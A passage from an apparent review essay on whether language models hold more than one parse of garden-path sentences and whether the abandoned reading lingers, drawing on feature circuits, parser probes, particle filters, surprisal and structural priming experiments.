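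### Do features for both readings fire together?

Hanna and Mueller therefore use a stricter test. They count a model as holding one reading if an ambiguous sentence activates only features for that reading, and several if the sentence activates features for more than one, for example if subject and object detectors are both active at "bill".

Hanna and Mueller ran Pythia on the ambiguous beginnings and recorded the labelled features in its last three layers. In both NP/Z and NP/S sentences, the features for each reading had an average activation between 0.27 and 0.41, and more than half of them were active. SAE features are inactive on almost all inputs, so Hanna and Mueller treat any activity as meaningful and conclude that the model represents both readings. But according to the abstract of the published version, most of the active features correspond to one reading.

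The average activations are weaker evidence than they seem because of how the researchers chose the features. A feature entered the circuit only if it had a large average effect on these same ambiguous sentences, so it had to be active on at least some of them. Both groups were therefore guaranteed an average above zero, even if the object detectors were active on 12 sentences and the subject detectors on the other 12.

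The shares of active features are more informative, because they show that some sentences activate features from both groups. If Pythia committed to one reading in every sentence, only one group could have active features in each sentence. The two groups' shares would then add up to at most 100%, and so would their averages over all the sentences. But both averages are above 50%, so they add up to more than 100%.

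This argument guarantees only a small overlap. If both shares were 55%, for instance, they could arise with both readings supported in only one sentence in ten. The argument also assumes that Hanna and Mueller counted the active features in each sentence and then averaged, which they don't state. The shares cover all the labelled features in those layers, not only those at the final noun, so a clause-end detector at "signed" and an object detector at "bill" would count as support for both readings even if no position supported both.

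Hanna and Mueller also report feature activations only for the ambiguous sentences, and only for Pythia, not for Gemma. The unambiguous "After the politician rejected the bill" rules out the subject reading. If Pythia's subject detectors were as active there as after "signed", their activity would not indicate that the model treats the subject reading as possible.

### What the parser probes add

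Hanna and Mueller's other test uses probes that Eisape and colleagues designed to predict the next step of a parser. A probe takes the model's states at two words, here "signed" and "bill", and gives a probability to each of three actions:

P(action a) ∝ exp( eₐ · MLP([h₁, h₂]) + bₐ )

The vectors h₁ and h₂ are the model's states at the two words in one layer. The small network MLP and the values eₐ and bₐ come from training on the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed sentences. Two of the three actions link the words, one for each choice of head. The third leaves them unlinked and moves on to the next word. Making "bill" a dependent of "signed" corresponds to the garden-path reading, and leaving them unlinked corresponds to the other.

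The probes favoured the link in NP/Z sentences and no link in NP/S sentences. This matches the model's own preference for the comma in the first type and "was" in the second. In every layer but the last, the probes still gave the less likely reading moderate probability. The last layer provides little evidence either way, because the probes there parsed poorly in general.

Hanna and Mueller also ran the probes on the unambiguous versions, where one reading should get no probability. The probes usually gave the correct reading more probability, although they did poorly on NP/Z sentences such as "After the politician arrived the bill". But in most cases they still gave some probability to the reading that the verb rules out. Part of the probability that the second reading gets in ambiguous sentences is therefore probably an artifact of the probe. It would be more useful to measure how much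 more probability this reading gets when the sentence allows it, which Hanna and Mueller don't do.

The "unlinked" action is also an imperfect sign of the subject reading. The probes learn the steps of a parser that links an object to its verb only after attaching the object's modifiers. In "signed the bill on taxes", the correct step right after "bill" is to leave "bill" unlinked, although it is the object. Some of the "unlinked" action's probability may therefore come from the chance that a modifier follows, which could help explain why the probes gave it some probability even after "rejected".

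Nor are the probes a fully independent check, because many of the circuit's features also influence the probes' judgements.

### From an average to a single sentence

To get stronger evidence, a researcher would first check whether subject and object detectors are both active at "bill" in a single sentence, and whether the weaker group becomes inactive when "rejected" or "arrived" replaces "signed".

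The next step would be to switch off the subject detectors and the object detectors separately in the same sentence. If both readings contribute to the prediction, switching off the subject detectors should make "was" less likely, and switching off the object detectors should make the comma less likely. Hanna and Mueller's clamping experiments show what the features can do at unusually high values, but not what they contributed before clamping.

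Even a positive result could mean that the model holds a loose set of cues for each reading instead of two complete analyses. In an NP/Z sentence, "bill" can be the subject of a new clause only if the opening clause ends at "signed". If the model keeps whole parses, strengthening the clause-end detector at "signed" should therefore strengthen the subject detector at "bill" and weaken the object detector. If the detectors didn't respond to one another, that would suggest the model holds separate cues instead of two complete readings.

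Other probing research suggests that transformers can store pieces of more than one parse. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) summarises a study in which Allen-Zhu and Li found signs of a parsing algorithm that uses items of the form [i, X, j], each meaning that the words from i to j can form a phrase of type X. A table of these items can include pieces of incompatible parses without listing each parse in full.

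The paper calls this "parallel parsing", but that phrase refers to carrying out many steps of a computation at once. A model could do that and still end up with a single parse. To avoid this confusion, Timkey and colleagues use the term "parse multiplicity" for the number of different parses a reader or model keeps at the same time.

### Fewer parses should mean more surprisal

For the hardest garden-path sentences, people slow down by over 300 milliseconds, while GPT-2's surprisal predicts a slowdown of about 8 milliseconds. One possible explanation is that GPT-2 keeps the correct parse as an alternative, while people often drop it. GPT-2 would then assign a fairly high probability to the word that settles the parse, even though that word greatly surprises readers.

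In *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing*, Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026) proved that dropping parses does have this effect in one class of models. A particle filter represents a reader's beliefs with a fixed number of particles, each standing for one possible structure. After each word, the filter gives more weight to particles that predicted the word well, then draws a new set at random according to those weights. An unlikely structure can be lost in the draw, and the filter cannot recover it.

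The effect on surprisal comes from the logarithm. One of their simulations has two structures. The deciding word has a probability of 0.004 under the wrong structure and 0.5 under the right one. The table compares a reader who keeps both structures with the average over many readers who each keep only one, drawn at random:

| Context before the deciding word | Every reader keeps both | Each reader keeps one |
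|---|---|---|
| 80% in favour of the wrong structure | 3.3 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 80% in favour of the right structure | 1.3 bits | 2.4 bits |
| Difference (the garden-path effect) | 2.0 bits | 4.2 bits |

The word's average probability is the same in both columns. In the first row, for example, it is about 0.10 whether every reader has an 80/20 mixture or four readers in five hold only the wrong structure. But surprisal is logarithmic, so very low probabilities raise the average surprisal sharply, and it roughly doubles when each reader commits to one structure.

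Averages over Pythia's test sentences have the same weakness, because a moderate average can come from moderate values for every sentence or from very high values for some and very low values for others. A transformer without added randomness computes the same states each time it processes the same sentence, so the variation would have to be between sentences instead of between readers.

The particle filter also predicts that a garden path gets harder as its ambiguous part gets longer, even if the extra words carry no information about the structure, because each added word brings another random draw that could lose the correct parse. This "digging-in" effect shrinks as the number of particles grows, and it vanishes in a model that keeps every parse. Maina-Kilaas and Levy note that an earlier study of recurrent neural networks, an older type of language model, instead found more difficulty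 after shorter ambiguous stretches. That is evidence against a small, randomly redrawn set of parses in those networks, but it doesn't show how many parses they kept.

### Limiting the number of parses

Timkey and colleagues used recurrent neural network grammars to measure how much a limit on the number of parses could contribute. An ordinary transformer has no setting for this limit, but these grammars build an explicit tree as they process a sentence. At each step, the model opens a phrase, closes one or predicts the next word from the tree so far. A search procedure keeps the k most probable trees after each word and averages their predictions, weighted by the trees' probabilities. The researchers trained 20 of these models and tried 12 values of k, from 1 to 1,000.

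The predicted garden-path effect was largest with 2 to 10 trees and smallest with one (k = 1). The result at k = 1 seems to contradict the hypothesis, but the researchers found that a single tree was usually a bad one, in both ambiguous and unambiguous sentences. The deciding word was therefore improbable in both versions, and the difference between them shrank.

A large k did not guarantee that the correct reading was present. Quite often, all 1,000 trees agreed on the wrong reading and differed only in other details, such as whether a prepositional phrase would follow. The researchers therefore built two extreme conditions by hand:

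- In the forced garden-path condition, they removed every tree that fitted the correct reading.
- In the fully parallel condition, they made sure that at least one correct tree was present. They replaced the ambiguous verb with an unambiguous one, collected the trees for that sentence, and put the original verb back into them.

The forced condition produced larger effects than the fully parallel one, as the hypothesis predicts, but both effects were far smaller than the human slowdown. At about 2 milliseconds per bit, a 300-millisecond slowdown would require an extra 150 bits of surprisal over three words. Dropping parses can raise a word's surprisal only as high as it would be under the wrong structure, and in these models that level was far too low. Timkey and colleagues therefore think that using a particle filter instead of their search procedure would not have changed the result.

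Ordinary sentences create another difficulty for the hypothesis. Surprisal predicted their reading times better as k increased, but raising k beyond about 25 helped little. If people had one fixed limit on the number of parses, the same k should work best for both ordinary sentences and garden paths.

These grammars have explicit trees and GPT-2 doesn't, so the experiment doesn't show how many readings GPT-2 keeps. But GPT-2's low surprisal at the deciding word is poor evidence that it had kept the correct reading available, because the grammars had low surprisal there even when they were limited to the wrong one.

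The missing time may come from a process that surprisal doesn't describe. In an earlier eye-tracking study by Timkey and others, surprisal could account for the garden-path slowdown in trials where readers did not go back to reread from the deciding word, but it greatly underpredicted how often they went back.

### Training GPT-2 to match reading times

*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* reaches a different result by changing the model's probabilities directly. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2, training the finished models further on the reading times that Huang and colleagues had collected. This reduced the error between the human times and the times predicted from surprisal. In each round, they held out one pair of sentences of each type, and the training sentences contained none of the ambiguous verbs or deciding words in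 the held-out pairs.

The smallest GPT-2 improved the most. At the word after the deciding word, its surprisal predicted these shares of the human slowdown:

| Type | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MV/RR | 7% | 73% |
| NP/S | 19% | 83% |
| NP/Z | 15% | 73% |

The fine-tuned model also ranked the three types in the human order, which the original did not. Training on one type helped with the others. Training on MV/RR sentences alone raised the predicted slowdown from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds for NP/S and from 18.1 to 48.9 for NP/Z. Predictions of reading times for ordinary text also improved, but the model became worse at its original task of predicting words. On one collection of stories, its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing among, rose from 53 to 80.

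The percentages depend on both surprisal and the rate that converts bits into milliseconds. In early trials, the models inflated the predicted slowdowns by lowering surprisal on easy words, which raised the rate. The researchers added a penalty to discourage this. But for the final test they re-estimated the rate from the fine-tuned model's surprisal on ordinary sentences, so a higher rate may still account for some of the gain.

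So a transformer can have surprisal close to human slowdowns without a separate mechanism for reanalysis. The experiment doesn't show whether that transformer holds one reading or two, because the researchers did not examine its internal states. In terms of the weighted average, fine-tuning could have reduced the weight of the correct reading before the deciding word. It could also have left the weights of the readings unchanged and made that word less probable under the wrong reading, which is where Timkey and colleagues located the problem in their grammars. Or it could have taught the model to lower the probability of verbs after certain sequences of words, without changing its readings. Comparing subject and object detectors in GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning would help distinguish these possibilities.

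Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, argues that a match of this kind is always possible in principle. For any pattern of reading difficulty d, one can define a language model q that reproduces it:

q(word | context) = exp(−d(word)) / Σ exp(−d(other words))

If only three words can come next, with difficulties of 1, 2 and 4, the formula gives them probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Their surprisals, using natural logarithms, are 0.35, 1.35 and 3.35, which is each difficulty minus 0.65. The surprisals fit the difficulties perfectly because they were calculated from them. Under mild conditions the same construction works for whole languages, so a matching model is evidence about how people process sentences only if there is an independent reason to choose that model.

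*An Existence Proof* raises the same worry and offers a partial answer. The researchers tried to teach GPT-2 another human reading pattern, which most accounts attribute to memory rather than prediction. People read "attacked" more slowly in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator". The best fine-tuned model captured only 22% of this difference. Across the three model sizes, the training also worsened most of the predictions for ordinary text, although the largest model improved on two of the three text collections. Cotterell replies in a footnote that this is a limit of what fine-tuning achieved, and that the theory excludes nothing.

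Cotterell wants researchers to derive the language model from known properties of the reader, such as memory limits. A cap on the number of parses is one such limit, but in Timkey and colleagues' experiment it was too weak to explain the slowdown.

### Measuring the change in structure alone

Zhou and colleagues keep the idea that readers spread their belief over several structures, but stop using the word's own probability as the measure of difficulty. They calculate how far the new word shifts a probability distribution over parse trees, which they call the syntactic belief update. If q is the distribution before the word and p the distribution after it, the update is a Rényi divergence:

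D_α(p ‖ q) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ_y p(y) · (p(y)/q(y))^(α−1)

The sum covers all possible trees y. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes the KL divergence, one of the two parts of surprisal. Higher values of α give more weight to trees whose probability has grown by a large factor. Suppose a reader gives one tree a 99% probability and another 1%, and the next word makes the two equally likely. The update is 2.3 bits by the KL divergence and 4.7 bits with α = 2.

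To get the distributions, the researchers built a parser from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and hid the words a reader would not yet have reached. The parser considers trees for the full length of the sentence because participants in the reading experiment could see from a row of dashes how many words were coming.

The belief update was the only measure tested that ranked the three types correctly, with NP/S easiest and MV/RR hardest. Ordinary surprisal predicted that MV/RR would be about as easy as NP/S. A third measure, based on the predictability of the next word's grammatical category, identified NP/S as the easiest type but did not separate the other two. Higher values of α brought the predicted slowdowns closer to the human ones, but all the predictions were still too small. The update also did not explain why some sentences are harder than others of the same type, perhaps because sentences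 of one type involve nearly the same change of structure.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that high values of α work better because people keep only the more likely parses, as in a particle filter. This is compatible with the grammar experiment, in which limiting the parses helped somewhat but was not enough. But this is their interpretation of the better fit, and they did not test it by varying the number of parses.

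Their parser has a distribution over many trees because they designed it that way, so its success is not evidence that a next-word model has one. It also recomputes its scores for the whole sentence whenever a new word appears, while GPT-2 and Pythia can't revise their earlier states. Measuring a belief update in Pythia would require probabilities for complete parses before and after the deciding word, but Hanna and Mueller's probes classified only the relation between one verb and one noun. Eisape and colleagues' original system combines such classifications into a full parse word by word, so it could be a starting point.

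## What becomes of the first reading once later words rule it out?

When "was" follows "After the politician signed the bill", "the bill" can no longer be the object of "signed". But a transformer doesn't change the states it already computed at "bill", so any features there that mark the word as an object remain. Hanna and Mueller tested whether such features affect how a model answers questions about the finished sentence.

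They wrote two yes-or-no questions for each sentence, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. For example, in "The boy fed the chicken smiled", someone fed chicken to the boy. The answer to "Did the boy smile?" is yes, and the answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no. Pythia-70m scored exactly 50%, so the rest of the experiment used only Gemma-2-2b, which answered 83.3% of the NP/S questions and 70.9% of the NP/Z questions correctly. There were 24 sentences of each type, so these scores are about 40 and 34 correct answers out of 48.

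### Repair, reanalysis or neither?

If Gemma repairs its first analysis, in Hanna and Mueller's sense, its answers should depend on structural features from before the deciding word, such as an object detector at "chicken". If it instead reanalyses the sentence, its answers should depend only on neutral features, such as word detectors, and perhaps on new subject and object features that it builds from them.

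To find out which features Gemma uses, the researchers searched for another circuit. This time the input was the whole sentence with its question, and the measure was the probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". They then compared this answering circuit with the circuit that chooses between readings before the deciding word:

overlap = features in both circuits / features in at least one of them

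The two circuits shared 0% of their features for NP/S and 0.2% for NP/Z. The most influential features in the answering circuits had no connection to either structure. Many promoted "Yes" or "No", and the "Yes" features were often active on expressions of agreement such as "Certainly" and "Of course".

Hanna and Mueller conclude that Gemma doesn't repair its first analysis, because its answers hardly depend on the structural features it computed earlier. They consider its behaviour closer to reanalysis, since new features produce the answer. But a person who reanalyses a sentence is thought to build a new syntactic structure, and Gemma's new features aren't syntactic.

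The researchers also changed the features of the reading circuit directly. Turning subject detectors up and object detectors off should have helped Gemma answer correctly, and the opposite change should have misled it, but neither made much difference. They then tried removing the ten features that most strongly favoured one reading or the other. Removing the NP/Z features for the garden-path reading raised accuracy on NP/Z questions from 70.9% to 72.9%, which is one more correct answer. Removing those for the other reading had no effect.

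The largest changes came from features found with MV/RR sentences. Removing those that favoured the garden-path reading raised accuracy on NP/Z questions to 79.2%. Removing those that favoured the correct reading lowered it to 60.4% according to the researchers' table, although their text describes this change as an increase too. If the table is right, both changes went in the direction one would expect if Gemma used some structural features to answer, but each amounts to only four or five questions.

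The near-zero overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because of how the features were scored. An object detector at "chicken" should make "Yes" more likely for "Did the boy feed the chicken?" but might make it less likely for "Did the boy smile?". If Hanna and Mueller averaged over both questions, the effects would partly cancel, while a feature that always promotes "Yes" would score high. Using the probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one would avoid this. Gemma's reading circuits are also far from complete, so the two tasks might share features that the search missed.

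The interventions don't depend on the yes-or-no measure in the same way, so they are better evidence that the labelled features matter little for the answers. But they don't show what happens at the deciding word. Gemma could use the object detector at "chicken" when it processes "smiled" and predicts the next word, then answer the question through a different mechanism. Hanna and Mueller acknowledge that they can't rule out a circuit for syntactic reanalysis.

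### What a wrong answer means

The comprehension questions come from research on people. Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, asked "Did Bill hunt the deer?" after sentences such as "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods". Participants who read whole sentences at their own pace wrongly answered "yes" 36.1% of the time. They made the same mistake 13.5% of the time after control sentences such as "While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods", where the deer can't be what Bill hunted.

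The control shows roughly how often people say "yes" because they are guessing or relying on general knowledge, so the difference of about 23 points is better evidence of a lingering misreading than the 36.1% alone. A longer ambiguous phrase also made the misreading harder to give up. When "the deer" became "the deer that was brown and graceful", wrong answers rose from 28.6% to 43.7%. People were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their correct ones.

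Hanna and Mueller report no such control for Gemma. Its wrong answers could come from the abandoned structure, from an inference about what boys do with chickens, or from a tendency to say "Yes". It also isn't clear that "yes" is always wrong. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, point out that the accurate answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?" is "not necessarily", although they follow the usual practice of counting "yes" as an error. The answer is clearer with verbs such as "washed", because in "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" the boy washed himself.

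In their experiment, people answered only 37.0% of the garden-path questions correctly, compared with 95.4% of simple questions such as "Did the deer run into the woods?". Whether the noun was a plausible object mattered more than the order of the clauses. People were less likely to say that the man hunted "the child" than that he hunted "the deer", even though the sentences have the same structure. Many language models showed the same pattern. In a second task, models split each sentence into two instead of answering yes or no. They were more likely to put the deer in the same sentence as "hunted" when the original was a garden-path sentence, so a preference for "Yes" can't fully explain their wrong answers in the first task.

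Larger models have this difficulty too. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting correctly answered 46.8% of questions about garden paths, but 93.7% of those about other hard sentences, such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". At a high setting, its accuracy on the four types of garden path rose by 29 to 55 percentage points, so written reasoning let it overcome most of the misreadings. In several smaller models, however, written reasoning made answers about garden paths worse. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that the other sentences mainly strain working memory, which models have plenty of, whereas a garden path requires the reader to discard an interpretation.

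### Does the first reading affect the next sentence?

A question forces the reader to go back to the garden-path sentence, so psycholinguists have also studied whether the abandoned reading affects later text when no question is asked. *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations* (Slattery, Sturt and colleagues, 2013) tracked people's eyes as they read "After the bank manager telephoned David's mother grew worried and gave himself...". Readers slowed down at "himself", which doesn't match "mother", whether or not a comma followed "telephoned". They must therefore have built the correct structure by then, with "David's mother" as the subject.

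In the team's other experiment, a sentence beginning "While Frank dried off the truck" turned out to mean that Frank dried himself. The next sentence mentioned Frank "drying himself off". On their first pass, people spent 341 milliseconds on "himself off" after the garden-path version and 301 milliseconds after the version with a comma. They didn't slow down this way when the sentence mentioned grass, which nobody would dry off, instead of the truck. Slattery and colleagues conclude that readers build the correct structure but don't fully erase the first one, so the two compete.

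Roger van Gompel and colleagues found that the first structure can also affect what people say next. In *The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences* (2006), participants read a sentence and then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". They were more likely to add an object, as in "washed the baby", after a garden-path sentence than after a version with a comma (33.6% versus 29.1% in one experiment). Reusing a recent structure is called structural priming. Here, the reused structure was one that the garden-path sentence had ruled out.

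Ding adapted the experiment for 24 open language models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters, 22 of which took part in the main test. Each model receives a prime such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", followed by a new fragment that shares no content words with it. Ding then compares the probabilities of two versions of the fragment:

L = log P(While the nurse washed the baby,) − log P(While the nurse washed, the baby)

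Both versions contain the same words, but the position of the comma makes "the baby" either the object of "washed" or the start of a new clause. A higher L means the model is more likely to treat the noun as an object.

### Removing the effects of the comma and the verb

Comparing the garden path with its comma version would not isolate the abandoned reading. A prime without a comma might simply teach the model that this writer leaves commas out, which would also raise L. The verb "hunted" might raise L because it often takes an object. Ding therefore uses four primes, which combine the presence or absence of a comma with a verb that can or can't take an object. The scores in this table are invented to show how the comparison works:

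| Prime | What raises L | Invented L |
|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Missing comma (0.5), verb (0.3), abandoned reading (0.7) | 1.5 |
| While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | Missing comma (0.5) | 0.5 |
| While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | Verb (0.3) | 0.3 |
| While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. | Nothing | 0 |

Ding subtracts the "slept" score from the "hunted" score, first for the primes without a comma and then for those with one. The difference between the two results is the residue of the abandoned reading:

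residue = (1.5 − 0.5) − (0.3 − 0) = 0.7

The effect of the missing comma cancels out within the first pair of brackets, and the general effect of the verb cancels out between the two pairs. The remaining effect requires both a missing comma and a verb that can take an object, the conditions for the garden path.

The residue was positive in all 22 models, and the uncertainty interval included zero only for Pythia-160M. It averaged 0.72 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which roughly doubles the odds that the model treats the new noun as an object. The residue was 76% as large as the effect Ding measured for "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", where the deer really is the object. It also appeared in two further sets of sentences, with medians of 0.36 and 1.05 nats. In Gemma-2-2b, the model Hanna and Mueller questioned, it was 0.65 nats.

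The four primes can't rule out a more specific habit of omitting commas after verbs that can take objects. Ding tested for this with "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", which has the same verb and missing comma, but "they" can't be an object. The garden path still raised L by 0.47 nats more than this prime did, after the same correction for the verb. About two thirds of the residue therefore depends on a noun that could be an object. Ding attributes the rest to the model expecting an object after "hunted", whether or not one follows.

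Another possibility is that models copy from the string "hunted the deer" without analysing the sentence around it. In "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", the same string appears, but the deer can't be the object of "hunted". The median effect of this prime was only 12% of the residue, but the effect was much larger in some of the stronger models (45% in Llama-3.1-70B and over 50% in two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models). In those models, part of the residue may come from combining neighbouring words in a way that the grammar of the full sentence doesn't allow.

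NP/S primes, such as "The student forgot the solution was in the back of the book", had a much smaller effect on the same fragments. The residue was positive in 19 of 22 models but only 0.03 nats overall. Even a real object in an NP/S prime had little effect (0.03 to 0.20 nats), probably because the prime and the fragment have different structures.

### An adaptation in the opposite direction

A garden-path sentence could also teach a model to expect the correct structure. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) summarises psycholinguists' two main explanations of structural priming. In the residual-activation account, people reuse a structure because it is still active, regardless of how surprising it was. In the error-driven account, people adjust their expectations after each wrong prediction, with larger adjustments after larger errors. The second account explains why a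 structure primes more strongly when it is unusual for its verb. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) found the same pattern in language models.

The accounts lead to opposite predictions for garden paths. If the object reading stays active, the model should treat the next noun as an object more often. If the model learns from its error at "ran", it should more often treat that noun as the start of a new clause. Ding found evidence of both effects in the same primes.

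The second effect, which Ding calls an adaptation, appears mainly in another measure, the model's surprisal at "cried" after "While the nurse washed the baby", without a comma. High surprisal means that the model had taken "the baby" to be the object of "washed". On this measure, the four-way comparison averaged only 0.05 nats, with reliably positive values in five models and reliably negative ones in four. A result near zero could mean that the prime has no effect here or that two effects cancel out.

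To separate them, Ding compared primes that differed in how strongly the model predicted an object after the verb and in how much the missing comma increased its surprisal at "ran". In all 22 models, a stronger prediction of an object went with a larger residue on both measures. In 21 of them, a larger increase in surprisal at "ran" went with lower surprisal at "cried" in the next garden-path sentence.

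Primes that surprise a model more might also differ in other ways. In a further test, Ding kept everything up to "the deer" fixed and changed only the continuation, so the object reading was equally strong in every version and only the surprise varied. More surprising continuations produced more adaptation in the three models where the earlier comparison between primes had shown this relationship, but not in two models where it hadn't. The earlier comparison replicated less well on new sentences, where the relationship with surprise at "ran" was confirmed in 9 of 15 models and the relationship with the expected object in only 6.

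Adaptation also explains why repeating the human experiment unchanged on language models gives a misleading result. Ding let 12 models complete the fragments freely and compared garden-path primes with comma primes, as van Gompel and colleagues had done. In seven models, completions contained an object reliably less often after a garden-path prime, by 17.6 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B. The models had often written garden-path sentences of their own, starting a new clause after "washed" without a comma. Up to 29% of completions did this, and the original method counts them as having no object. Once Ding excluded them, objects were more common after a garden path in all 12 models. Van Gompel's participants spoke their completions aloud, so they had no punctuation to imitate.

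### Where does later text find the abandoned reading?

The states at "the deer" are identical in the garden-path sentence and in the sentence where the deer is the object. The states at "ran into the woods" come later and can reflect the correct structure. A model that continues with "While the nurse washed" can attend to both sets of states, and Ding used activation patching to find out which of them carries the remaining trace of the first reading.

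For each layer, Ding took the model's states at "the deer" from the version with a comma, where the deer is already a subject, and inserted them into the garden-path sentence. The model then recomputed everything after that point. When it processed the new fragment, it could attend to the replacement states at the noun phrase, the recomputed states of the main clause, or both, depending on the experiment. All other states were the original ones. Ding made the same replacement in the "slept" sentences and subtracted its effect, in case the inserted states carried information about the comma itself.

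A value of 1 in this table means that the replacement left the residue unchanged, and 0 means that it removed the residue completely:

| Model | Residue left after replacing "the deer" | Residue left after replacing "ran into the woods" |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.28 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.01 | 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.01 | 1.89 |
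| Nine models together | 0.37 | 1.01 |

In every model, the noun phrase carried more of the residue than the main clause. In the two largest models, replacing the noun phrase removed almost all of the residue, although the uncertainty intervals allow for up to about a fifth to remain. Replacing the main clause in those models nearly doubled the residue, which makes sense if the main clause carries the adaptation that normally works against it. The surprisal at "cried" fits this explanation, since in all nine models it fell when Ding replaced the noun phrase and rose when Ding replaced the main clause.

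The noun phrase may not be the only source of the residue, despite the value of 0.01. When Ding replaced both the noun phrase and the main clause, between 0.32 and 0.67 of the residue remained. Ding's explanation is that replacing both also removes the adaptation. But something must still favour the object reading, and the main remaining difference from the comma version is the missing comma after a verb that can take an object. In the largest models, the effects of the missing comma and the adaptation may roughly cancel out when only the noun phrase is replaced. This would also fit the test with "they", in which about a third of the residue didn't depend on having a possible object.

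Two control experiments make it unlikely that patching removes the residue merely by disturbing the model or by adding information about a comma. When the replacement states came from "While the man slept the deer", which has no comma, patching still removed more than half of the residue in all seven models tested. When they came from another copy of the garden-path beginning, preceded by an unrelated sentence, 70% to 111% of the residue remained. So the effect depends on whether the inserted states represent the deer as a subject or an object.

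In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B, replacing the states in only the upper half of the network had no effect on the residue, so later positions seem to get the abandoned reading from the lower and middle layers.

### Is the abandoned reading a single direction?

A linear probe could read the deer's grammatical role from the states at the noun phrase. Ding trained it on sentences without a comma and tested it on sentences with one, so it couldn't succeed just by detecting the comma. Its accuracy was 96% to 99% in all seven models tested.

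As with other probes, this shows only that the information is present. Ding tested whether later text depends on it by shifting the states at "the deer" along a single direction, from the average for objects to the average for subjects, in the middle half of the layers. This left 0.50 to 0.92 of the residue. Shifts of the same size in random directions left 0.42 to 0.83, and the object-to-subject direction did better than random in only three of the seven models.

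A random shift can therefore remove a large part of the residue, so a reduction after a shift along the role direction is weak evidence that this direction carries the reading. Another version of the direction reduced the residue more than random directions did in all seven models, but it came from comparing objects without a comma to subjects after a comma, so it also contained information about punctuation. Ding concludes that the abandoned reading is spread over several directions. The patching experiments support the claim that the noun-phrase states matter, but they don't identify which part of those states is responsible.

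Little behavioural evidence backs up the patching, either. Ding tried to strengthen the object reading by adding context, such as a sentence about the man tracking the deer since dawn. Under the plan, the context had to raise the probability the model gave to an object in more than 70% of the sentences. It did so in only 48% to 64%, so Ding treats the test as uninformative.

### Corrected statements

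An explicit correction, like a disambiguating word, adds new states without erasing the old ones. Ding gave nine models texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and measured how they continued "To confirm, the meeting is on". In the control version, the first sentence was about a dinner on Thursday, so "Thursday" appeared just as often but was never the day of the meeting.

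In eight of the nine models, the corrected version made "Thursday" more likely relative to "Monday" than the control did, by 0.6 to 2.3 nats. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it made Thursday relatively less likely. These results don't establish Ding's remark that these models "still prefer" the corrected value, Thursday, because they measure only the change between the two versions. A model that gives Monday odds of 100 to 1 in the control and 20 to 1 after a correction has moved 1.6 nats towards Thursday but still strongly favours Monday, the right day.

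Ding blocked attention between selected positions to trace how the old value reached the answer. In six models, blocking the answer's attention to the first statement left that statement's influence intact, but blocking attention to it from all later positions largely removed the influence. The positions in between, including the correction, must have passed the value on, unlike in most of the garden-path experiments. In Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the answer depended much more on direct attention to the first statement, similar to the way later text depends on "the deer" after a garden path.

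### Why the two studies don't contradict each other

Hanna and Mueller found that Gemma's answers hardly depend on the structural features it computed before the deciding word, whereas Ding found that later text does depend on states from before that word. The results differ at least partly because the models were given different tasks. To answer "Did the man hunt the deer?", a model can use the plausibility of the event, the wording of the question and any preference for "Yes". It needs none of these to continue "While the nurse washed", but a recent example of a noun in object position may help.

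Ding tested whether the two kinds of lingering are correlated. Models answered "yes" much more often after the garden path than after the comma version, and more often still when the ambiguous phrase was long, as people do. But the sentences that produced the most wrong answers did not produce the largest residue. Across sentences, the correlation ranged from −0.30 to 0.15 in the ten models that handled the control questions well. Both measures were fairly consistent when Ding split the data in half, so noise is unlikely to explain the weak correlation. A model can evidently answer "no" and still be influenced by the object reading, or answer "yes" for reasons unrelated to it.

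The residue also doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between repair and reanalysis. When the model uses the object reading at "the deer" to process later text, it relies on earlier structural information, as in repair, but it repairs nothing because that information belongs to the wrong structure. Slattery and colleagues' account of human readers is a closer match, since the model has one analysis at the noun phrase and another in the main clause, and both can affect what comes next.

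Ding's experiments identify positions and layers, not features, so nobody has yet built a feature circuit for the residue. Gemma-2-2b would be a natural place to start because it has public SAEs, its residue is close to the average, and Hanna and Mueller have already labelled many of its subject and object detectors. Ding didn't include it in the patching experiments, however. A researcher could switch off the object detectors at "the deer" and see whether the four-way comparison, measured with Ding's L, gives a smaller result.

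Hanna and Mueller found the grammatical detectors mostly in the later layers of their models, but changing the upper half of the network in two of Ding's models did not affect what remained of the first reading. If Gemma works the same way, the features that make a comma likely after "the bill" may not be the ones that carry the object reading into the next sentence. Researchers would then have to start with features in earlier layers at the noun phrase and trace which attention heads retrieve them when the model reaches "washed".

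## How do models settle the sense of an ambiguous word?

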